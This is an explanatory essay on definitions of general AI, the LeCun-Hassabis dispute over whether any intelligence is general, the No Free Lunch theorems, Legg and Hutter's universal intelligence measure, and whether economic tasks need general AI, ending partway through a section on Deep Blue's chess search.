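# Whether general AI is possible, and whether economic tasks require it

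## What general intelligence, narrow capability and economic tasks mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, about the range of cognitive tasks that humans can. For most of the history of computing, working AI was narrow, with each system limited to one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Whether general AI is possible is a question about intelligence and computation, while whether machines can do paid work depends on the particular tasks, so the two answers may differ. Forecasters who treat these as one question tend either to take a machine's success at a hard task as a sign that general AI has arrived, or to take their doubts about general AI as a reason to think that paid work is safe from automation.

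Claims about whether AGI has arrived can differ without contradicting each other, because they use different definitions. In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported the company's view that Astra likely marks the start of AGI, which OpenAI defines by economically valuable work. Two weeks later, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser) pointed out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, and that by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

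### Tasks, jobs and the systems that do them

A task is a piece of work with a definable result, such as reading one scan or writing one report. A job is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relationships for which an employer takes on one person. Dorsey, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes between describing work by its tasks and activities and describing it by the worker's abilities and skills. These descriptions are easy to confuse. A radiologist needs years of medical training to read a scan, but this doesn't show that a machine would need the same abilities to do the task.

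Narrow capability is skill at one task or a small family of tasks, regardless of what else the system can do. A specialist system is designed or trained for a single domain. Examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, on broad data, and people use it for many tasks. The term "general-purpose" describes the model's training and use, and does not imply that the model is general AI. Developers call a model an agent when it pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, though Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of the word.

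How well a system performs and how broad its abilities are are separate measurements, and a system can improve on one without improving on the other. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses both to classify systems in a grid. It lists AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as narrow systems with "superhuman" performance, the highest level. It lists the ChatGPT of 2023 as a general system, but only at the "emerging" level, which means about equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.

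### Two questions that divide the definitions

There are dozens of definitions of general AI, and they differ mainly on two questions. The first is whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks include anything at all, anything humans can do, or only what is important or valuable. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) maps the definitions using these two questions as axes.

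*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the widest range. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, including a person. The range includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and the formula gives simpler environments more weight. Deep Blue scores near the bottom of this scale because it collects a great deal of reward in one complicated environment and almost none anywhere else. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation and picks the best action nine times out of ten.

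Legg and Hutter see the difference between learning and doing as one of time scale. Someone who solves a hard problem at once may have met it before, and someone who solves it after a huge number of blind attempts may need no intelligence either. They judge intelligence by whether someone adapts as fast as the problem allows. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless group their definition with those that stress ability over adaptability. This seems a poor fit, because an agent that does not know which environment it is in has to find out what brings reward before it can reliably collect any.

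*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across tasks within human experience, given the knowledge its makers built in and the experience it has had. Skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they like at a fixed task. Chollet uses chess to explain why people find this hard to accept. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have used some broader ability to learn it, and an onlooker can fairly infer that the player is intelligent. The same inference fails for a program that acquired its skill in another way. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had defined the field in 1968 as making machines do tasks that "would require intelligence if done by humans". People easily forget the condition "if done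 by humans", which leaves open whether a machine needs intelligence to do the same tasks.

Chollet also grades how far a skill stretches:

- Local generalization covers fresh cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system has never seen.
- Broad generalization covers a whole domain, including situations its designers did not foresee. Driving anywhere is one example, and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is another.
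- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Chollet reserves "generality" for the human version of this, and concedes that it is general only in a limited sense.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the current test in the series that Chollet began. The test counts the moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares that with the number humans need.

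Morris and colleagues also use the range of human tasks as their standard, and they require a system to learn as well as perform. Their "Competent AGI" performs at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Its English prose, for example, is compared with that of people fluent in English. It must also be able to learn new skills, since no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. It does not have to perform physical tasks or be deployed, so a system that could do the work counts even if nobody lets it. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100%. Three years later, researchers have not settled these questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests still miss much of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons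 with people, so two competent testers could place the same model at different levels.

The remaining definitions are based on paid work. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the systems do the work or whether they learned it recently. Morris and colleagues approve of ignoring mechanism but see two weaknesses. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. And economic value seems to appear only once someone deploys the system, so a law or a social objection could keep a fully capable machine from qualifying. The word "most" is arguably loose as well, because counting work by hours, by wages and by number of distinct tasks will give three different dates for the arrival of AGI.

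The economic approach is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". As quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson's test requires AI programs to "be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and it measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The standard is severe because machines must do whole jobs, some of which need a body. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks it as more demanding than asking a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree.

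Nilsson argues that if a machine had true human-level intelligence, machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the "pragmatic" view that grew out of this, on which an AI that makes humans obsolete in most practical matters counts as having human-level general intelligence. This converse does not follow from Nilsson's claim, just as the fact that every surgeon can sew does not make everyone who sews a surgeon. One can still adopt the converse as a definition, and the 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* comes close to doing so. It treats AGI as something like a word processor, a product that covers enough tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone, with no single scientific property behind it. Under that definition, the question of whether economic tasks require general AI becomes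 trivial, because general AI means whatever does the economic tasks.

| Definition | Do the tasks, or learn them? | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Learn and perform, with reward as the measure | Every computable environment |
| Chollet | Learn, from little experience | Tasks within human experience |
| Morris and colleagues | Do most of them at a set level, and learn new ones | Human cognitive tasks |
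| OpenAI's charter | Do them, better than humans | Most economically valuable work |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do them, acceptably | Jobs that people hold, physical ones included |

A system could meet the definition in the fourth row but not the one in the second if it did most valuable work using skills that took vast amounts of data to train and that it could not extend. Unless another meaning is specified, "general AI" usually refers to the human range, meaning a single system that can do, or learn to do, roughly what people can do with their minds. This definition has the advantage of separating the question of whether general AI is possible from the question of whether economic tasks require it.

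### Three claims, and what counts as evidence for each

Arguments about AI and work mix up three claims:

- People can build general AI.
- A general AI could do a given task.
- Some system that is not general AI can do that task.

Someone can consistently believe that people can build general AI and that a given task does not need it. For example, humans, who are general by the human-range standard, can do long division, but so can a pocket calculator, which does only arithmetic. Similarly, a future general AI might play chess well, but less well than the specialist program Stockfish already does. Someone can also think general AI is impossible and still expect specialist systems to take over a large share of paid tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues hold a similar view. They deny that even humans are general, observe that humans are still useful, and conclude that AI can be powerful without generality.

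A general AI could do many tasks almost by definition, but not necessarily all of them. The "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues has to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, so it could fail at some and be mediocre at others where a buyer wants the best. It also doesn't have to be able to do physical work, such as mending a roof. Even when a general AI can do a task, it may cost more than anyone would pay.

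One working specialist system proves that its task does not require general AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether general AI is possible. If a general-purpose model does the task, broad training was sufficient, but we don't know whether it was necessary until someone tries a narrower approach. If no machine can yet do a task, that is even weaker evidence about whether it requires general AI. The obstacle may be a lack of generality, but it may also be a lack of training data, sensors, dexterous hands or customers.

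Chollet accepts performance at a single task as a proper measure of success when people only want the system to handle the task as first specified. The measure is not enough when the system must cope with situations its makers did not plan for, or when the task itself changes. So a specialist's success on the version of a task that its designers specified may not show whether a specialist can handle the version that comes up at work.

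### One office job in five tasks

Take a clerk who handles a company's bills. The job contains five main tasks:

1. Read incoming invoices and enter the figures.
2. Match each invoice to an order.
3. Answer suppliers who ask when their money will come.
4. Schedule payments so that the company does not run short of cash.
5. Write a monthly summary for the finance director.

Suppose that for each of these some narrow system does it well: a document reader, a set of matching rules, a program for drafting routine email, a scheduling algorithm and a report generator. Every task in the job then has a system that does it, but no single system does every task. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. If D(s, t) means "system s does task t", then ∀t ∃s D(s, t) is true here and ∃s ∀t D(s, t) is false. The second formula implies the first, but the first does not imply the second, just as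 every lock in a building can have its key without there being a master key.

The economic definitions leave unclear whether each system must have the whole range of abilities or the systems can have it between them. Both readings are possible because the charter's "systems" and Nilsson's "programs" are plural. On the second reading, a large enough collection of specialized systems would be AGI, even though none of them could do anything outside its own domain.

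Even if each task can have its own narrow system, some of those systems may never be built. For example, a clerk may handle a disputed invoice from a foreign supplier six times a year, in a slightly different form each time. A specialist system for these disputes may be feasible, but six disputes a year would not justify the cost of building it.

The other is that building the systems separately is the cheapest way to get the work done. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five specialists costs $20,000 to build and connect, the set costs $100,000. If a general-purpose model can do all five tasks after $40,000 of setup and checking, the company will buy the model, even though none of the tasks requires it. But if ten thousand companies want the same invoice reader, a vendor can spread the cost among them and sell it for very little. The company will then use the specialist for invoices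 and the general-purpose model for the other four tasks. Which arrangement is cheaper depends on how many buyers share a task and how much work it takes to connect the systems, and neither can be inferred from the fact that a specialist is possible.

Even if machines do all five tasks, the clerk's job may remain. Someone still has to notice that a familiar supplier's bank details changed overnight, decide whether to pay, and answer for the decision. Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, says that where AI has had a large effect, the result has been displacement rather than replacement, with people moving to other tasks, many of them new, such as setting goals, monitoring the systems and fitting their decisions together. The tasks themselves can also change. Davis, also in OECD work, cautions that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so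 a machine's score on human abilities may be a poor guide to its usefulness. For example, if suppliers start sending invoices as structured data, the reading task disappears without any AI having learned to do it.

When a machine takes over a task, such as chess, driving, predicting a protein's shape, reading a scan or completing a paid project, three questions should be kept separate: what people thought the task required, how the system does it, and whether its ability carries over to other tasks. Researchers use "transfer" to mean a gain on one task from training on others. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes a system worse at another.

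## The dispute over whether any intelligence can be general

In December 2025, two of the best-known researchers in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said it does not in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode released on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialized. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still cannot do what any cat can.

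Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialize somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered human brains and large AI models to be approximately such systems. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

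Hassabis used "universal intelligence" to mean ability across every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and not just across the human range. He and LeCun agree that humans lack universal intelligence, but they disagree about whether humans have general intelligence. In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors replied that they were not conflating the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind. Their case rests partly on a theorem.

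### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result about search algorithms. A search algorithm tries inputs one at a time, sees the value of each, and uses what it has seen to choose the next, as a program might when looking for the cheapest delivery route. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂, their first theorem is:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

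Here f is a problem, meaning one way of assigning values to the inputs, and the sum runs over every possible f. The number of inputs tried is m, d is the list of values found, and P is the probability that the algorithm finds that list. Since the two sums are equal for every list, the two algorithms perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the values found. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest.

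Wolpert had already proved a No Free Lunch theorem for learning, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) discusses it alongside the one for search. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs and has to predict the labels of others. It is scored only on inputs it has not seen, since otherwise it could do well by memorizing. If every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error under the usual ways of counting errors.

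Suppose an engineer tests a new kind of rope with a light, a medium and a heavy load, using a fresh piece each time. The rope either holds or snaps, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. A learner sees the results for the light and heavy loads and has to predict the medium one. Whatever it sees, exactly two of the eight patterns fit, and the rope holds the medium load in one and snaps in the other. If all eight are equally likely, then every learner is right 50% of the time on average, including one that always answers "snaps".

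But a real rope that snaps under one load also snaps under a heavier one, so only four of the eight patterns can occur, the ones that never go from 1 back to 0. A learner could use a simple rule to predict the middle result from the outer two. If they agree, it predicts the same result, and if they differ, it predicts a snap.

| Light, medium, heavy | Prediction for medium | Right? | Can a rope do this? |
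|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | No | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | No | No |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

If the four real patterns are equally likely, the rule is right 75% of the time. No rule can do better, because the second and third patterns look identical to someone who sees only the outer results. The same rule scores 25% on the four impossible patterns, so it averages 50% over all eight. A learner that always predicted the opposite would score 25% on the real patterns and 75% on the impossible ones.

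Search works the same way. An engineer who wants to snap the rope in one try should use the heavy load, which snaps it in three of the four real patterns, while the light load does so in one. Across all eight patterns, each load snaps it in four.

So the learner's advantage comes entirely from a true assumption about ropes. The theorem implies that no learner can succeed without assumptions about the world, but it doesn't limit how well a learner can do on the problems that actually occur.

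Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the search version holds for a set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling the same values among the inputs. A set containing 0, 0, 1 would also need 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, so the set of real rope patterns does not qualify. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of the eight patterns qualify. The fraction becomes negligible for larger problems, and Igel and Toussaint report that the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to qualify.

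The theorem still matters because an algorithm's assumptions have to match the problems it meets. Wolpert points out that showing that some problems are more likely than others does not by itself justify a particular algorithm. In a world where the only patterns were 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, the rule for ropes would be wrong every time.

Wolpert illustrates the point with a standard practice in machine learning, in which researchers hide part of the data and keep whichever learning algorithm predicts the hidden part best. Keeping the worst algorithm instead would do just as well when averaged over all possible problems, yet it is hard to imagine a scientist doing that. Scientists therefore rely on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has managed to write down. The problem of justifying that assumption is a modern form of David Hume's question about what justifies expecting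 the future to resemble the past.

But this worry applies to specialists as much as to generalists. A chess engine and a physician also rely on regularities in the world that they cannot prove in advance. Generality depends on whether one set of assumptions fits many different tasks, which the theorem does not address. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects the premise of equal likelihood as absurd for real situations, because the world is "massively structured". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the real problems people care about share much of their structure, and that the built-in tendencies of neural networks match it well. If this is right, a single learner can be good at many things.

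### A measure of universal intelligence and its ideal agent

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula for the score of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
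- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits about one billionth. An agent therefore has to do well in simple environments to score highly. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because equal positive weights over infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simplicity because they see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the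 polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

They also use the weighting to answer the No Free Lunch theorem, which they say cannot apply to a measure that gives environments unequal weights. They allow that some broader theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but in 2007 they knew of none.

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that could have produced its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out how much future reward each course of action would bring across these environments and takes the best one.

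No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. To know K(μ), a computer would have to establish that no shorter program does the same job. Some of the shorter candidates run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Even if someone supplied the values of K, there would be far too many possible futures to compare. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test, which can only estimate an agent's score.

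The preference for simplicity is the most disputed part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and success across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. Wolpert similarly objects that attempts to refute his theorem with this kind of mathematics simply assume that some problems are more likely than others. Another problem is technical, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher, but they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple languages. The formula is best understood as stating one assumption about the world precisely, without proving it.

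Legg and Hutter come close to LeCun's view that people are not universal. They describe the human brain as quite specialized for handling information from the senses, and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as a person on their scale. But a low score doesn't limit how good someone can be at human tasks. LeCun and his co-authors reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could have strong ability across all computable environments. This objection seems to treat the scale as a target. A scale can be useful even if nothing can reach the end of it, just as physicists measure temperature from absolute zero although no refrigerator can reach it.

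### Turing machines and finite time

Hassabis appealed to Turing machines to argue that brains are general in a stronger sense than being good at human tasks. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A person with a pencil and enough paper can in principle do the same, since following a procedure only takes patience, but some procedures would take too long to be practical. For example, if a chess program examines a million positions before each move, a person working through its instructions by hand at one position a minute, without sleep, would need almost two years per move.

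In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Their main reply is that even if it is, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Humans can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules for labelling inputs, but the same is true of every finite system, whatever its design or size, so this limit does not single out humans as specialized. For example, if an input consists of 40 yes/no facts, there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Writing down an arbitrary rule for labelling them takes about 1.1 trillion bits, so a system with one gigabyte of memory, or 8 billion bits, can represent only a tiny fraction of these rules. Almost all of the rules it cannot represent are long, patternless lists that people have never needed for work,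 science or survival. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that all but a tiny share of possible sequences have close to the maximum complexity, which means they cannot be compressed much.

Hassabis's argument also has a weakness, because even an ordinary laptop is a Turing machine, apart from its limited memory. 4gravitons observes that people who pursue general AI clearly want something else, since they already have computers. Hassabis was careful to speak of *learning* anything computable, which is a much stronger claim than being able to run any program that someone else supplies. A laptop can run a program that translates Finnish, but it won't develop that program itself from a year of exposure to the language. People seem general because they find good procedures for themselves, from limited experience, over a wide range of tasks. How wide that range is and how much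 experience they need have to be measured, because neither can be derived from the theory of Turing machines.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues say that evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, and that people cannot see which abilities they lack. Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it. Writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. Many animals can also do things that people cannot, such as navigating by echo.

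They then argue that specialists win wherever resources are limited. Their evidence comes from several fields:

- In ecology, an organism that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any one of them.
- In markets, firms that fall below the standard of performance in their line of business disappear.
- In machine learning, tasks that compete for a model's capacity can cause negative transfer.
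- In planning, finding a good sequence of actions can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and a system that handles only a restricted class of situations can avoid the worst cases.

They also point to the success of AlphaFold, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry.

One step in the argument is that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each. This holds only if work on one task never helps with another. Suppose ten office tasks all require reading English, learning to read takes 90 units of training, and each task then takes 10 more. Ten separate specialists would need 1,000 units, while one system that learned to read once and then learned all ten tasks would need 190. If only 190 units were available, ten specialists would get 19 each, and none would learn to read. If the tasks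 had nothing in common, the single system would save nothing, and learning one task might interfere with another. Whether specialists do better therefore depends on how much the tasks share, and for software that can't be determined from ecology.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They also note that many large models send each query to a specialized part of the network, and they count this as a victory for specialization. It is one inside the model, but definitions of general AI are about what the whole system can do, and the same system still handles a user's contract, poem and spreadsheet.

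They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a goal in place of general AI. An AI has SAI if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how quickly an AI learns new skills. The definition does not require any particular design, but they favour systems that learn from unlabelled data, build an internal model of how the world works, and use it to plan.

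The proponents of SAI say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which also rates a system by how efficiently it learns. They object to his word "general" and to his use of human performance as the benchmark, and these seem to be the largest differences. Anything with SAI is a general AI by the human-range definition, because it can learn every human task and then surpass people at it. SAI is the more demanding standard. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed a similar overlap in LeCun's earlier statements. LeCun denied that there is any such thing as AGI, yet expected machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI.

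The objections to "general" also apply to "adaptable". Over all possible problems, no learner adapts better than any other, for the same reason that no learner predicts the middle rope better. SAI avoids this result by covering only human tasks and tasks with "utility", a word that Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define. Definitions of general AI that are limited to the human range avoid it in the same way. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's definition because testing it would require an ever-growing list of tasks, but measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing what to teach it.

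SAI and general AI still differ in emphasis. Some definitions of general AI require a system to have all its skills at once, whereas a system with SAI might learn accounting this month and lose it next month while learning chemistry. A developer who follows the SAI definition would also put more effort into fast learning than into many ready-made skills, and would go beyond tasks that people already do.

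### Human brains as proof that general AI is possible

The best-known argument that general AI is possible starts from the fact that people exist:

1. People can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive tasks that people do.
2. A human brain is a finite physical system.
3. Engineers could in principle build another physical system that does what a brain does.
4. Therefore a machine with the human range of abilities is possible.

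Step 1 is ambiguous, because no single person is a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a concert violinist. The human species covers the range of occupations much as a set of specialist systems would. A single brain can learn any of a great many occupations, and perhaps three or four in a lifetime. The argument therefore supports the possibility of a system that can learn any of these occupations, but gives much less support to the possibility of one that has mastered them all at once. A machine might get around this limit, because its owner could copy it after each course of training, but the brain is not evidence for that.

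Most of the disagreement is over step 3. Some philosophers deny that the brain is a computer, or a machine of any kind. The usual reply is that AI needs to match what the brain accomplishes, not copy how it works. That reply assumes that some machine can match it. Legg and Hutter argue that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics to any desired precision, and that no experiment has found an exception. If so, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. They say that a proven upper limit on the universal intelligence of computable machines, together with evidence that humans score above it, would count against this view. Nobody had produced either when they wrote.

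If step 3 is granted, the conclusion follows, but it does not establish when general AI could be built, what it would cost or which method would work. Similarly, stars prove that nuclear fusion is possible, yet engineers have spent decades trying to get cheap electricity from it. The conclusion also covers only the human range, not universal intelligence. It still answers the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that finite resources make broad ability unworkable, because brains already support learning across the human range with finite memory, time and energy. They can hardly object to this, since SAI would require more.

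### The objection that the concept is empty

Some critics think the question of whether general AI is possible has no clear meaning. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wrote in October 2025 that general intelligence is like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Vallor considers it an outmoded concept that refers to nothing real, and thinks a richer scientific account explains better whatever the concept was meant to explain. The 4gravitons post that quotes this remark explains that scientists now divide intelligence into many capabilities that can occur in different combinations. Its author largely agrees with Vallor about the science, and treats AGI as a kind of product.

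Vallor may well be right that no single ingredient makes people intelligent. That would undermine a research programme that set out to find the ingredient and install it in a machine. It would also be a reason to doubt that a system that succeeds at one task must have the other capabilities. But it would not rule out general AI, just as rejecting phlogiston did not lead chemists to conclude that wood could not burn. If intelligence is a collection of capabilities, a machine could have all of them, and someone could check by testing it on the tasks.

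Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, make a more political objection. They call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mainly suit the people who offer them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no short definition of it, while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI used a threshold of $100 billion in profit to define it. Hanna and Bender argue that talk of AGI helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability, and that it distracts from present social problems.

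The profit threshold supports their case well, because a company could meet it by selling huge numbers of a narrow product. Their advice to ask what a speaker gains from the term is useful when the speaker is raising money. But misuse of the term does not show that every definition of it is empty. The definition by Morris and colleagues requires median adult performance on most cognitive tasks. Although it leaves some borderline cases unclear, it would exclude a calculator and include a machine that could do everything an office worker does at a desk.

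Hanna and Bender also object to inferring that a program can do important social and economic work because it is proficient at one thing, such as predicting words. This is a different kind of objection because it concerns what programs can do, and one can test it on particular pieces of work without using the term AGI.

### Which disagreements are about words

LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In January 2026, a month after the exchange, both spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune (2026) reported that both said large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis described the systems of the time as "nowhere near" that level.

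| Question | LeCun | Hassabis | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a finite system do well at every computable task? | No | No, it has to specialize somewhat | Nothing |
| Is the human range of abilities "general"? | No | Yes | A word |
| Can machines match people across that range? | Yes, eventually | Yes | Nothing |
| Were the language models of January 2026 a path to it? | No | No | Nothing |
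| Should developers aim for one broad system? | No, for adaptable specialists | Yes | What works best |

Only the last row contains a disagreement about machines, which is partly about cost. Developers can investigate this disagreement by training a broad system and a narrow one with the same resources and comparing them on the same task.

LeCun's more important disagreement is with people who expect language models to reach human level through more scale. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him telling an interviewer in May 2025 that this is "just not going to happen". He called the goal "human-level AI", so he evidently considers it meaningful and objects only to calling it general. One of his reasons for doubting that scale will be enough, which Goldfeder and colleagues repeat, is that a language model produces its answer piece by piece and its errors accumulate. If each step has a probability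 e of going wrong, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this gives 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. The second assumption fails when a model runs the code it has written and fixes the faults that turn up, so the formula cannot show that long tasks are out of reach, and testers have to set long tasks to find out.

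LeCun has since said that current language models are not intelligent at all. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argues that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. On that definition, a model could prepare a company's accounts well without being intelligent, provided that this year's accounts resemble the ones it learned from. If they didn't, the company would have reason to care whether the model could solve new problems.

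## Chess: a task once thought to need general intelligence

The founders of AI took up chess because they expected it to teach them about thinking in general. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, but it took forty years.

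The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a stronger claim in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, called this prediction "thoroughly disproved" after the 1996 match, in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2, but before Deep Blue won the May 1997 rematch by a single point.

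### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue combined a search function with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to Alan Turing in the early 1950s. The search lists the program's legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then the program's answers to those, and so on, forming a tree. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch, giving higher numbers to positions that are better for the program. In a method called minimax, the program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest.

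Pruning lets the program skip most of the search. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees a position worth at least 3. It then considers move B and finds that one reply leads to a position worth 1. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 1, and the program can skip every other reply to B without missing the best move.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead for each side leads to about 35⁸ final positions, or 2.3 trillion. A program that examines 200 million positions a second would need about three hours to search them all. If it happens to try the best moves first, pruning cuts the number to about 2 × 35⁴, or 3 million, which takes less than a fiftieth of a second. Real programs fall between these extremes because they have to guess which moves to try first.

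Deep Blue averaged 200 million positions a second, according to the design slides its builders showed at the Hot Chips conference. The machine had 30 connected computers with 16 chess chips each, and every chip had its own circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and controlling the search. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, puts the speed of one chip at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. All 480 chips could in principle have reached about a billion, but it is hard to divide a search tree so that every chip always has useful work.

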